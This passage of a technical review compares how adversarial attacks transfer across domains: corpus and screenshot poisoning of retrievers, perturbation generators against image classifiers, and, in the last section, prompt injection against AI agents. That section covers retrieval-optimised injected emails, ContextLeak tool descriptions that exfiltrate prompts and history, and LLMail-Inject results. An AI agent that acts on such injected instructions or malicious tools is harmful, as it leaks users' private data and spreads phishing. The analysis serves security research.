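MSMARCO was a better source than Natural Questions for nearly every combination of target and retriever in the AGGD tests. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* suggests that this may be because MSMARCO has more training data, with about 533,000 query–passage pairs compared with 133,000 for Natural Questions. MSMARCO's wider range of subjects is a more plausible reason. Sample size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because 133,000 questions are already enough to locate the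 source's centroid very precisely.

Ben-Tov and Sharif propose a similar explanation for their own transfer results. They built GASLITE passages on broad samples from MSMARCO or Natural Questions and inserted them into other collections. The attacks transferred, and did notably better on collections about a single field, such as FiQA and SciFact, than on broad ones. They hypothesize that a varied source helps the attacker craft passages that work on many kinds of query, including those of a narrower target.

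This is plausible under the centroid account, because k-means spreads the passages from a broad source over many directions, and one passage may lie near the narrow target's queries. Those queries lie close together, so that passage can succeed on many of them. A broad source may also contain some queries from the target's domain, which would give the attacker some knowledge of that domain.

However, the narrow targets differ from the broad ones in other ways. Their corpora are much smaller, so crafted passages face less competition. Most of the retrievers were trained on MSMARCO, which may have made them less vulnerable to attacks on its queries. Running SciFact's queries against a corpus padded with MSMARCO passages would remove the difference in size.

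These experiments also cover only half of the supposed asymmetry, because both sources were broad. Nobody built passages on financial questions and used them on general ones. A narrow target does not guarantee success either. SCIDOCS covers only scientific papers, yet it was among the hardest targets for Zhong and colleagues, perhaps because finding citations differs so much from answering questions.

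### Attacks on screenshots of documents

Some newer retrievers turn a screenshot of each document into vectors instead of extracting its text. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, attacked two of these retrievers, DSE and ColPali. DSE represents a document with one vector, while ColPali uses several. Attackers can change pixels gradually, so they don't need to search for text that produces the required vector.

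Their attack starts from an existing screenshot x₀ and repeats the update

xᵢ₊₁ = Clip[ xᵢ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵢ)) ]

The attack repeats this update 3,000 times. L is a loss that falls as the screenshot becomes more similar to the attacker's queries, α is the step size, and Clip keeps the pixels within their valid range. Each update uses the sign-of-the-gradient method that Goodfellow and colleagues used on photographs. Besides changing the screenshot directly, Zhuang and colleagues optimised a separate layer of noise, and a border around an otherwise unchanged page.

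They tested the attack at three levels of difficulty:

- **Predefined queries.** They took ten questions from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write nine similar ones for each. The attacker optimised a screenshot for one group of ten and attacked the same ten. As starting points, the researchers chose 100 screenshots that DSE had ranked as the least relevant in a corpus of 1.2 million. Every attack put its screenshot first for every query, on both retrievers.
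- **Unseen queries from the same domain.** The attacker optimised one screenshot for about 30,000 training questions and attacked 3,610 others. With the direct version, it ranked first for 11.8% of them on DSE and 10.3% on ColPali, and reached the top 10 for 41.9% and 26.4%.
- **Queries and documents from other domains.** The attacker used the same training questions, but the researchers inserted the resulting screenshots into the ten collections of a benchmark called Vidore, which includes medical, business, scientific and administrative documents.

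The table shows how often the direct attack reached the top 5 in seven of the ten Vidore collections. For comparison, one screenshot reached the top 5 for 32.4% of unseen queries from its own domain on DSE and 20.5% on ColPali.

| Vidore collection | DSE, 1 screenshot | DSE, 100 screenshots | ColPali, 1 screenshot | ColPali, 100 screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docv | 69.2% | 89.4% | 20.2% | 52.3% |
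| Infov | 52.8% | 85.2% | 36.6% | 68.8% |
| Synthetic, government | 7.0% | 42.0% | 5.0% | 29.0% |
| Tabfquad | 2.5% | 27.9% | 15.4% | 39.6% |
| Arxiv | 2.6% | 13.2% | 6.6% | 25.0% |
| ShiftPr | 1.0% | 7.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Tatdqa | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% |

Transfer depends far more on the target collection here than it did for text passages on Contriever. On DSE, a single screenshot did better on Docv and Infov than on unseen queries from its own domain, but it almost never worked on Tatdqa. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the attack fails where the target differs most from the source, and note that ShiftPr has French documents and queries. They do not explain the Tatdqa result separately, and they did not measure how much the collections differ.

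Corpus size could explain part of the success on Docv and Infov, because the Vidore collections are far smaller than the corpus of 1.2 million screenshots. A smaller corpus should make the attack easier, so size cannot explain the failures.

Using more screenshots partly made up for the attacker's missing knowledge. The attacker built one screenshot for each cluster of training questions, and increasing the number from one to 100 raised success on DSE from 7% to 42% for the synthetic government queries. On Tatdqa, success stayed below 3% on both retrievers, so covering more of the source's questions helped little there. To save computation, the researchers built all the screenshots from a single starting document. The choice of starting document made little difference to success within the source domain, but the researchers did not check whether this holds in other domains.

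## Image attacks learned on one kind of image and used on another

Unlike corpus poisoning, an attack on an image classifier changes the query itself, which is the input image. The attacker either adds one fixed pattern to every image or uses a generator that perturbs each image differently. The generator's training images serve the same purpose as the sample queries in search attacks.

Most of the experiments involve ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In some, the attacker trains on other pictures and attacks an ImageNet classifier. In others, the attacker has only ImageNet and attacks classifiers of birds, cars or house numbers.

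### How the attacker trains a generator

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* sets out a training procedure that later attacks mostly follow:

1. Take a batch of images x from the source domain.
2. Pass them through the generator G, which may change them without limit.
3. Move every pixel back to within ε of its original value: x′ = min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε)). The usual limit is 10 brightness steps.
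4. Pass both x and x′ through the surrogate, a finished classifier whose weights stay fixed, and compute a loss.
5. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust the generator's weights, and repeat with the next batch.

To attack the victim's image, the attacker runs it through steps 2 and 3 once. This takes far less time than optimising a pattern for each image, and the attacker no longer needs the surrogate.

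The attacker doesn't need labelled images either, because the surrogate's prediction for the clean image can serve as the label. An ImageNet classifier assigns one of its 1,000 classes to a painting or a comic, even if none fits.

### Comparing clean and attacked scores

Let f(x) be the surrogate's scores for each class, before it converts them to probabilities, and let y be its predicted class for the clean image. The obvious choice is to maximise the cross-entropy CE(f(x′), y), which rises as class y loses probability on the attacked image. The 2019 attack, which later papers call CDA, uses a "relativistic" loss instead:

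maximise CE( f(x′) − f(x), y ).

In an invented example with three classes, the surrogate gives a clean image the scores 6, 2 and 1, and its attacked copy 5, 3 and 1. The first class still has a probability of 87% on the attacked copy, so the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to that class's score is only 0.13 in size. The relativistic loss uses the attacked scores minus the clean ones, which are −1, 1 and 0. These differences give the first class a share of only 9%, so the gradient is 0.91 in size. The generator therefore receives a strong training signal even while the surrogate classifies the attacked image correctly.

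With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as training images, attacks trained with the relativistic loss changed 75% to 87% of the labels on four other ImageNet classifiers, compared with 66% to 79% for ordinary cross-entropy. Naseer and colleagues argue that the relativistic loss teaches the generator a contrast between clean and attacked images that doesn't depend on the domain. But this comparison used only paintings for training, so it doesn't show whether the loss helps specifically with changes of domain. It might help just as much when the attacker trains on ImageNet photographs.

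Matching the training images to the victim's did not always help. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, a generator trained on comics changed 58.2% of ResNet-152's labels, compared with 52.6% for one trained on ImageNet and 47.9% for one trained on paintings. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the generator trained on ImageNet changed the most labels, 53.0%, compared with 42.6% for comics and 41.0% for paintings.

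The generator trained on paintings even did better than the one trained on ImageNet against victims with adversarial training, which had been trained on attacked images as well as clean ones. With changes limited to 16 brightness steps, the paintings generator succeeded on 65% to 75% of images across three such victims, compared with 36% to 61% for ImageNet and 23% to 47% for comics. Longer training made the attack weaker against these victims, so the researchers stopped early to get the best generator, but a real attacker might not know when to stop.

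### Attacking the middle of the surrogate

CDA's loss uses the surrogate's final scores, which refer to the surrogate's own classes. A classifier of bird species has no score for "fire truck" or "teapot". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, therefore took their loss from a middle layer, where networks tend to represent more general features such as shapes and textures. Their attack, BIA, trains the generator to

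minimise cos( f_L(x′), f_L(x) ),

where f_L(x) is the surrogate's representation of the image at layer L and cos is the cosine similarity. No label appears in the formula. The attack succeeds if the loss of general features also confuses a classifier that uses them for another task.

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has ImageNet and public ImageNet classifiers but knows nothing about the victim's model, its training data or its classes, and cannot try out images on it. They also tested two additions:

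- **Random normalisation** changes the average and spread of the pixel values at random during training. Image collections differ in both. The spread in ImageNet, for example, is about twice that in SVHN, a collection of house numbers.
- **Attention** averages all the feature maps in layer L, to find the parts of the image to which the surrogate responds most, and gives those parts more weight in the loss.

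They tested these attacks on two groups of victims. Models in the first group classify small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN. Models in the second distinguish 200 bird species, 196 car models or 100 aircraft types. The table shows the victims' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Attack | Small images | Birds, cars and aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
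| None | No attack | 85.4% | 90.9% |
| DenseNet-169 | CDA | 65.1% | 61.9% |
| DenseNet-169 | BIA | 66.7% | 29.2% |
| DenseNet-169 | BIA with random normalisation | 62.9% | 27.7% |
| DenseNet-169 | BIA with attention | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| VGG-16 | BIA | 59.9% | 51.1% |
| VGG-16 | BIA with random normalisation | 57.3% | 43.2% |
| VGG-16 | BIA with attention | 59.7% | 40.7% |

On birds, cars and aircraft, the middle-layer loss is far more effective than CDA's. On small images, BIA does slightly worse on average than CDA with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, but results vary widely between datasets. BIA trained on VGG-16 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.3% to 22.5%, but on SVHN only from 96.0% to 90.4%. Random normalisation lowered the SVHN figure further to 88.0%, so matching the spread of pixel values helps only a little there.

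The best surrogate also depends on the target. DenseNet-169 is much better than VGG-16 for birds, cars and aircraft, but worse for small images, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim cannot tell which to use.

Both additions help even when the domain stays the same. On seven ImageNet classifiers, including the surrogate VGG-16, BIA lowered average accuracy from 74.2% to 24.9%. Adding random normalisation lowered it further to 17.9%, and adding attention instead lowered it to 19.6%. Some of the improvement on birds, cars and aircraft may therefore come from better transfer between models.

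The middle-layer loss shows the same pattern. CDA, which attacks the final scores, works slightly better than BIA on the surrogate but worse on other models. On the surrogate VGG-16, CDA left an accuracy of 0.4% and BIA 1.6%. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier that neither attack had used, CDA left 36.3% and BIA 25.4%.

### Attacking one feature at a time

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, noticed that generators trained to disrupt a whole middle layer add almost the same pattern to every image. One such attack, LTP, maximises the squared distance between the layer's representations of clean and attacked images. They found that it strongly disrupted only a few of the layer's 512 neurons (channels that each record where in the image a particular feature appears) and left 83% largely unaffected. The most disrupted neurons all responded to similar circular textures, so the attack is likely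 to fail if the victim model doesn't rely on those textures.

Their method, NAT, trains a separate generator for each neuron j, to

maximise ‖ f_Lʲ(x′) − f_Lʲ(x) ‖².

Because training 512 generators on all of ImageNet would take too long, Nakka and Alahi first trained each one for about 15 minutes on 3% of the images. They then kept the 40 that transferred best to a separate classifier, DenseNet-121, and trained those fully. An attacker can use the top-ranked generator alone or use several to make different attacked versions of the same image.

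They used VGG-16 as the surrogate and tested the attack on birds, cars and aircraft, with three victims in each domain.

| Attack | Average accuracy of the nine victims |
|---|---|
| No attack | 90.81% |
| CDA | 70.67% |
| GAP (an early generator with ordinary cross-entropy) | 69.78% |
| BIA | 50.93% |
| LTP | 50.06% |
| FACL (also uses the image's frequencies) | 44.05% |
| NAT, one version of each image | 40.94% |
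| NAT, ten versions | 17.97% |
| NAT, forty versions | 12.38% |

The comparison includes only the basic form of BIA. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, BIA with attention lowered average accuracy to 40.65%, about as good as NAT with one version, using the same surrogate and what appear to be the same victims. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, it lowered average accuracy to 20.75%. Choosing a better surrogate therefore improved the attack more than training on single neurons did.

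The figures for ten and forty versions count an attack as successful if any version changes the label. They apply to an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and see or guess which version worked. The older attacks in the table had only one attempt per image, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from NAT's different patterns and how much from the extra attempts.

### Surrogates trained without labels

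Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, looked for more general features in surrogates trained without human labels. They used two vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and calculate how they relate to one another. DINO is trained to give similar representations to different views of the same image, which makes it sensitive to overall shape. MAE is trained to fill in hidden patches and captures more texture.

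The dSVA attack uses a generator to reduce the cosine similarity between the representations of clean and attacked images in each of two networks. It takes these representations from the networks' internal attention calculations because attacking a layer's complete output worked less well. On ImageNet victims, using both networks instead of one raised the success rate by an average of 13.7 percentage points.

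The next table gives success rates by victim design, averaged over birds, cars and aircraft. The dSVA figures are for one of several versions, which uses both networks and weights the loss by their attention.

| Victim's design | BIA from DenseNet-169 | dSVA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.4% | 64.2% |
| SENet154 | 59.1% | 79.2% |
| SE-ResNet101 | 54.5% | 66.0% |
| Average | 68.0% | 69.8% |

The averages are almost the same, although each attack does much better on some victims. Wu and colleagues don't report the victims' accuracy on clean images, but they follow the set-up of *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, where it was about 91%.

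On small images, BIA sometimes did better than dSVA. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, it succeeded on 68.3% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 55.5% for the best version of dSVA. Wu and colleagues point out that the CIFAR victims have a design similar to VGG's. No attack reached a 13% success rate on SVHN or STL-10.

### The victim changes with the domain

Moving an attack from ImageNet to bird images also changes the victim, which is a different model with different classes. BIA, NAT and dSVA all change the images and the victim together, while CDA's experiments with paintings changed only the generator's training images.

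| Experiment | Generator's training images | Surrogate learned from | Victim learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA, main tests | Paintings, comics or ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| CDA with ChexNet | Paintings, comics or X-rays | Chest X-rays | ImageNet |
| BIA, NAT and dSVA | ImageNet | ImageNet | Birds, cars, aircraft (BIA and dSVA also small images) |

The victim's design can matter more than its domain. When Zhang and colleagues trained BIA on VGG-16, the victims' average accuracy under attack ranged from 45% for aircraft to 60% for cars across the three domains, and from 34% for ResNet-50 to 61% for SENet154 across the three designs. But domain made the larger difference for dSVA, whose success rate ranged from 55% on cars to 79% on aircraft.

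A fairer comparison keeps the design fixed. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* includes ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet and for each of the three other domains:

| ResNet-50 victim | No attack | BIA from VGG-16 | BIA from DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.6% | 25.4% | 7.0% |
| Birds | 87.4% | 32.7% | 21.8% |
| Cars | 94.4% | 39.6% | 9.6% |
| Aircraft | 92.2% | 28.9% | 8.0% |

With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, the victims for ImageNet, cars and aircraft all keep about a tenth of their clean accuracy, and the victim for birds keeps a quarter. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the victims in all four domains keep between 31% and 42%. For victims of this design, moving from ImageNet to another domain therefore weakens the attack only a little, if at all.

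The victim classifiers may also depend on ImageNet, because developers often build specialised classifiers by taking a network trained on ImageNet and training it further on their own images. Such a classifier may keep many of the general features that the attack targets. If so, success against bird and car classifiers is weak evidence that the attack would work on one trained from scratch on unusual data. Researchers could test this by attacking two bird classifiers of the same design, one trained from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights.

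Changing the victim's design can weaken an attack even when the domain stays the same. Nakka and Alahi also ran NAT against 41 ImageNet classifiers. With one version of each image, it changed 84.0% of the labels on convolutional networks, the surrogate's family, but only 25.0% on vision transformers. All nine victims in their cross-domain test were convolutional networks. Nakka and Alahi warn that these victims all derive from ResNet, which may favour some ways of choosing the generators. When they used ResNet-152 instead of DenseNet-121 to choose the 40 generators, the victims' average accuracy fell from 13.6% to 9.5%.

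### Surrogates trained on other data

CDA's experiments with ChexNet, the pneumonia detector, help separate the effects of the surrogate's design and its training. ChexNet has the same design as DenseNet-121, one of the ImageNet victims, so an attack learned on ChexNet should work well on that victim if transfer depended mainly on design.

A generator trained on paintings against ChexNet, which has the same design as DenseNet-121, changed 29.0% of DenseNet-121's labels, compared with 17.1% for random noise. A generator trained on the same paintings against ResNet-152, which has a different design but was trained on ImageNet, changed 75.2%. In this case, the surrogate's training mattered far more than its design. ChexNet was trained on different images and for a different task, so the result doesn't show which of these makes it a poor surrogate.

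The generator's training images had a smaller effect. With ChexNet still as the surrogate, training on comics raised success on DenseNet-121 to 31.8%, while training on chest X-rays, the surrogate's own domain, lowered it to 20.5%, hardly better than noise. Naseer and colleagues note that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, and X-rays have little of it. They also had only about 10,000 X-rays, compared with 50,000 comics and 80,000 paintings, so sample size may have contributed.

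In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards and colleagues (2021) varied how many training examples or classes the surrogate and victim models shared. They found no simple relation between overlap and attack success, and the pattern differed between datasets. An attacker therefore can't estimate the chance of success from the amount of shared data alone.

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) proposed the DUMB taxonomy to describe such differences. It has eight cases, based on whether the attacker and victim have the same source of training data, the same model architecture and the same balance between classes. The attack from ChexNet on DenseNet-121 keeps the architecture and changes the data, while the attack from ResNet-152 does the reverse. The taxonomy doesn't cover the images on which the attacker trains a generator, so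 describing CDA's experiments requires a fourth criterion.

### Why targeted attacks transfer less easily

All the attacks so far in this section are untargeted, meaning they succeed if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, out of 999 for an ImageNet classifier.

The number of labels is only part of the reason. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. An untargeted attack has to push the image out of its current region, and it can often do this by disrupting features that many models rely on. A targeted attack must also push the image into the target class's region, and the boundaries differ between models. A direction that leads to "fire truck" in the surrogate may lead to some other class in the victim.

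The difference between untargeted and targeted attacks is large when the attack optimises a separate pattern for each image. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, untargeted PGD, a standard method of this kind, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.6% to 45.5% with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, ran targeted PGD with VGG-19 as the surrogate and a limit of 16 brightness steps instead of 10. ResNet-50 gave the chosen label to only 0.3% of the attacked images.

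Their own attack, TTP, relies less on the surrogate's class boundaries. The attacker collects about 1,300 photographs of the target class and trains a generator to make attacked images resemble them as a group. If P′ is the distribution of the surrogate's outputs for attacked images and Q the distribution for the photographs, the main part of the loss is

minimise KL(P′ ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P′).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. One further term makes the added pattern survive changes such as rotation and cropping, and another makes the similarities among the attacked images match those among the photographs.

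Naseer and colleagues tested ten target classes on nearly 50,000 ImageNet photographs each. The table shows how often each model predicted the target class, with VGG-19 as the surrogate.

| Targeted attack | VGG-19 (surrogate) | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one pattern per image | 95.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| CDA | 98.3% | 16.2% | 8.4% |
| TTP, trained on ImageNet | 98.5% | 45.9% | 32.6% |
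| TTP, trained on paintings | 97.4% | 42.9% | 31.0% |

All four attacks nearly always succeed on the surrogate, so the differences come from transfer between models. Replacing the ImageNet photographs with paintings lowers TTP's success rate by at most three percentage points here. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, paintings gave a slightly higher rate, 71.4% compared with 68.7%.

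The choice of surrogate matters much more. TTP reached 78.3% on WideResNet-50 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 92.6% with four ResNets together. Adversarial training remained an effective defence. Even the four-ResNet version produced the chosen label only 1.2% of the time on a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of one brightness step per pixel.

In these tests, the attacker changed only the generator's training images. The target-class photographs still came from ImageNet, and the victims used ImageNet's labels. To make a bird classifier report a particular species, an attacker needs some idea of which features the classifier associates with that species, and an ImageNet surrogate may have no class for it.

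In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) found that targeted attacks can succeed even when the surrogate and the victim have no classes in common. They worked out which of the surrogate's classes correspond to which of the victim's, then aimed the attack at a surrogate class related to the label they wanted from the victim. Unlike an untargeted attack such as BIA, this method requires the attacker to know the victim's classes, or at least how the victim labels some images.

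## Malicious tools and injected text aimed at AI agents

Unlike an attacker who perturbs an image, an attacker who targets an AI agent usually cannot change the query. Instead, they place text where the agent will read it along with the query, such as in an email, a web page or a tool description. The text is meant to make the agent do something the user never asked for. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

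As in corpus poisoning, the attacker has to write the text in advance. Someone who publishes a malicious tool on a public marketplace doesn't know who will install it or what task they will give their agent. The attacker also doesn't know which other tools the agent can choose from, or what the user has already told the agent.

### The two stages of an attack

An injection succeeds if the text reaches the model's context (everything the model reads before it responds) and the model then acts on it. For a query q,

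P(success | q) = P(in context | q) · P(model acts | in context, q).

The first probability depends on how the text gets into the context. If the agent searches a corpus, the attacker has the same problem as in corpus poisoning. If the user asks for the latest emails, or the agent always loads the descriptions of all its tools, the text gets in no matter what the query is about.

The second probability, that the model acts on the text, depends mainly on how readily it follows instructions from untrusted text. It may also depend on the query, since an instruction that fits the user's task could look more legitimate. When the text describes a malicious tool, the model acts on it by choosing that tool over others, some of which may suit the task better.

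### Getting past the retriever

Many studies of prompt injection skip the retrieval stage and put the malicious text straight into the model's context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested how often a retriever would select such text if it had not been optimised for retrieval. They took 100 ordinary queries from each of 11 standard search collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each query, they inserted a text that told the model to ignore everything else and give a fixed answer. The retriever, GTE-ModernBERT, never placed the inserted text in its top five results.

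This matches the search experiments, where an unoptimised message never reached the top 10. But Chang and colleagues used the same text throughout, and its subject was unrelated to the queries. A false claim about vaccines might rank higher for questions about vaccines. In their abstract, they more cautiously describe such text as "rarely retrieved".

They then optimised a short prefix for each query. Their method needs only the vectors that an embedding service returns, so it also works on proprietary retrievers:

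1. Draw 5,000 random strings of ten tokens, with every token equally likely at first.
2. Attach each string to the malicious text and measure the similarity between the result and the query.
3. Keep the best fifth of the strings, and make their tokens more likely at the positions where they occur.
4. Repeat for 30 rounds and use the best string.

With prefixes of five to ten tokens, the malicious text ranked in the top five results for nearly every query on most of the collections. MSMARCO and ArguAna were harder, but prefixes of about 15 tokens usually succeeded for more than 80% of queries. On MSMARCO, the fifth-ranked genuine document had an average similarity to the query of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. A prefix costs about $0.21 per query with an OpenAI embedding model.

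This attacker knows the exact query. Chang and colleagues partly relaxed that assumption by rewording the queries after the attacker had built the prefix, which lowered the attack's success by less than 10% on most collections. Optimising the prefix for several wordings at once removed the loss. They did not test new questions on the same subject, which the concept-level search attacks cover.

Agents also reword queries. Chang and colleagues gave an agent access to a real person's emails from the Enron collection, plus one malicious email for each of ten likely questions, and the agent often searched with its own version of the user's question. In a test with malicious emails designed to spread a phishing link, copying the user's question into the email put it in the top five only 56% of the time with GPT-4o as the agent's model, while the optimised prefix did so every time.

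### Acting on text already in the context

The same email experiments show how much knowing the query helps at the second stage. In one condition, Chang and colleagues wrote the malicious text without using the query and assumed that the retriever had returned it. In another, the text included both the optimised prefix and a copy of the user's question, and the retriever returned it at least 98% of the time. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

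| Attacker's aim | Agent's model | Text written without the query, already in context | Text fitted to the query, then retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread a phishing link | GPT-4o | 77% | 84% |
| Spread a phishing link | GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 74% |
| Email all the user's contacts | GPT-4o | 100% | 98% |
| Email all the user's contacts | GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 84% |
| Run malicious code, one agent | GPT-4o | 2% | 2% |
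| Run malicious code, one agent | GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 22% |
| Run malicious code, several agents | GPT-4o | 58% | 80% |
| Run malicious code, several agents | GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 36% |

Fitting the text to the query raised success in four rows and lowered it in three. With only ten questions and five runs of each, some of these differences may be due to chance. The attacker's goal and the agent's model had a larger and clearer effect. Text written without knowledge of the query got GPT-4o to email every contact each time, but almost never got it to run code when it worked as a single agent.

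In the phishing test on GPT-4o, the email with the copied question succeeded 38% of the time overall. It reached the top five in 56% of cases, and if all the successes came from those cases, the agent acted on the email in about 68% of them. The email with only the optimised prefix was always retrieved and succeeded 66% of the time. The copied question therefore did worse because the agent found the email less often.

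### Tool descriptions trained on simulated users

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a malicious tool that steals information available to the agent in *ContextLeak*. A tool normally receives only the arguments that the agent passes to it, so the attacker writes a name and description that make the agent choose the tool and pass it private material, which may be the user's prompt, the conversation history or the list of installed tools. The tool's code then sends this material to the attacker. The experiments begin after the victim has installed the tool.

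The attacker trains a language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write the names and descriptions. The training uses 800 shadow users, which play the same role as shadow queries in search attacks. Jia and colleagues built them from ToolBench, a public collection of tasks for agents, with 80 from each of ten domains such as email, finance and travel. Each shadow user has a prompt, a conversation history written by GPT-4o, and three to five harmless tools.

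In each of 300 training rounds, the model writes 512 candidate descriptions. The attacker tries each one on a randomly chosen shadow user, in their own copy of the agent, and gives it the reward

R = 1 + R_arg if the agent selects the tool, and R = 0 otherwise.

R_arg measures how much of the private material C the agent put into the arguments A:

R_arg = ½ · [ 1 − Lev(C, A) / max(|C|, |A|) ] + ½ · exp( −3 · | |C| − |A| | / max(|A|, 1) ).

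Lev is the number of words one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and |·| is a text's length. The first term rewards an exact copy, and the second penalises a copy of the wrong length. For tool lists, R_arg is the share of tool names that the agent reveals. Since the shadow users are drawn at random, training maximises the average reward over their distribution. The attacker's knowledge of real users affects training only through the choice of shadow users.

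Jia and colleagues tested the attack on four groups of victims, none of whom shared prompts, histories or tool lists with the shadow users. Two groups came from ToolBench and two from a different collection, ToolAlpaca. In each pair, one group covered domains used in training and the other covered new ones, such as shopping, social media and transport. The ToolBench group with training domains had 200 victims, and the other three groups had 100 each.

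In the table, "selected" is the share of victims whose agent chose the malicious tool. "Copied" measures how accurately the agent passed on the private material, from 0 to 1. For tool lists, it is the F1 score, which combines the share of real tools revealed with the share of revealed names that were correct.

| Victims | Prompt: selected | Prompt: copied | History: selected | History: copied | Tool list: selected | Tool list: copied |
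|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, same domains | 92% | 0.99 | 89% | 0.85 | 86% | 0.68 |
| Same dataset, new domains | 82% | 1.00 | 82% | 0.81 | 76% | 0.57 |
| New dataset, same domains | 87% | 0.99 | 90% | 0.90 | 88% | 0.84 |
| New dataset, new domains | 83% | 0.98 | 74% | 0.88 | 70% | 0.89 |

The selection rate falls most clearly when the domain changes. Moving to new domains lowers it by 7 to 10 points within ToolBench and by 4 to 18 within ToolAlpaca. Changing only the dataset has little effect. With groups this small, a gap of 4 or 7 points could be due to chance, but the rate is lower in new domains in all six comparisons.

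Copying accuracy does not fall consistently. Prompts are copied almost perfectly in every group, while tool lists are copied less accurately in ToolBench's new domains but more accurately throughout ToolAlpaca. Jia and colleagues write that the fully matched group gives the best results on every measure, but this is not true of their own figures for tool lists. ToolAlpaca's tool names may be easier to reproduce, since the score counts only exact matches and some names in the experiments are long.

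The copying scores also exclude victims whose agent did not choose the tool. Multiplying each score by the share of victims whose agent did choose it gives the average over all victims, counting those who leaked nothing as 0. For tool lists, the average is 0.58 for the fully matched group, 0.43 for new domains in ToolBench and 0.62 for new domains in ToolAlpaca. The ToolAlpaca victims, who were least like the shadow users, therefore leaked slightly more than the matched group. For prompts, the average falls from 0.91 to 0.81–0.82 in new domains.

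Results differ more between individual domains than they do, on average, between familiar and new ones. When the attacker wanted the conversation history, agents chose the tool for 65% of victims in the medical domain, which was part of the training, and for 90% in news media, a new domain. Each domain had only about 20 victims, so these rates are rough.

It is also unclear how much this attacker knows about the new domains. The trained model takes a task category as part of its input and writes a tool for requests in that category. Jia and colleagues don't say which category they entered for the new domains. If they entered the victim's own, such as "commerce", the attacker knew the subject of the task even though the training had not covered it. The experiment would then show that the trained model transfers to new domains, but not that a fixed tool description does.

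The attacker needs little knowledge of the domain, but the wording of the injected text still matters. A simple hand-written injection, with no training on shadow users, got agents to choose the tool for only 11% to 15% of the matched victims. Jia and colleagues did not test this injection in the new domains.

Changing the model can matter more than changing the domain. When the attacker's goal was to obtain the prompt, the selection rate fell from 92% on Qwen-3-8B, the model used in training, to 60–82% on six other models. In a separate test, Jia and colleagues trained the attack on Qwen3.5-9B and used it against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had 20 tools to choose from. The agent chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. The test changed the model, the agent software and the number of competing tools together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of each.

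### Email attacks moved to other tasks

ContextLeak trains its attacks automatically, while *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected attacks from people through a public contest. The 839 participants wrote emails meant to make an email assistant send a message that its user had not requested, producing 208,095 distinct attack texts.

These attackers knew a lot about the query. The simulated user made a fixed request at each level, and the organisers told participants how the assistant would select emails. The attacker's email always entered the context at two levels, while at the other two a retriever had to find it among emails about a named project or budget.

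In the first phase of the contest, about 362,000 of 371,000 submissions reached the assistant's context, but fewer than 1% succeeded from start to finish. Most failed because a defence detected them or because the assistant did not send the right message. For attackers who know what the user will ask, getting into the context was the smaller obstacle, though the two levels without retrieval make it look smaller.

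Abdelnabi and colleagues later tested whether the attacks would transfer to other settings, using GPT-4o as the model:

| Setting | What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Nothing (baseline) | 58% |
| Coding agent | System instructions, user's task and presentation of the emails | 37% |
| File upload | A language model rewrote the attacks for a new goal | 28% |
| Calendar deletion | A language model rewrote the attacks for a new goal | 45% |

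The coding agent gives the best comparison with the baseline, because the attack texts and the attacker's goal stayed the same. Success fell by 21 points, or a little over a third. But the change of domain was modest, because the agent read the emails as a data file, the user asked it to summarise topics or patterns in them, and it still had a tool for sending email. An attack planted in source code, for an agent asked to fix a bug, would be a harder test.

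The experiment has no in-domain baseline for file upload or calendar deletion. Agents may delete calendar entries more readily than they upload files, regardless of who wrote the attack. Measuring the loss from transfer would require comparing the rewritten attacks with attacks people wrote for those goals from the start. The experiment also lacks a plain, unoptimised instruction as a lower reference point.

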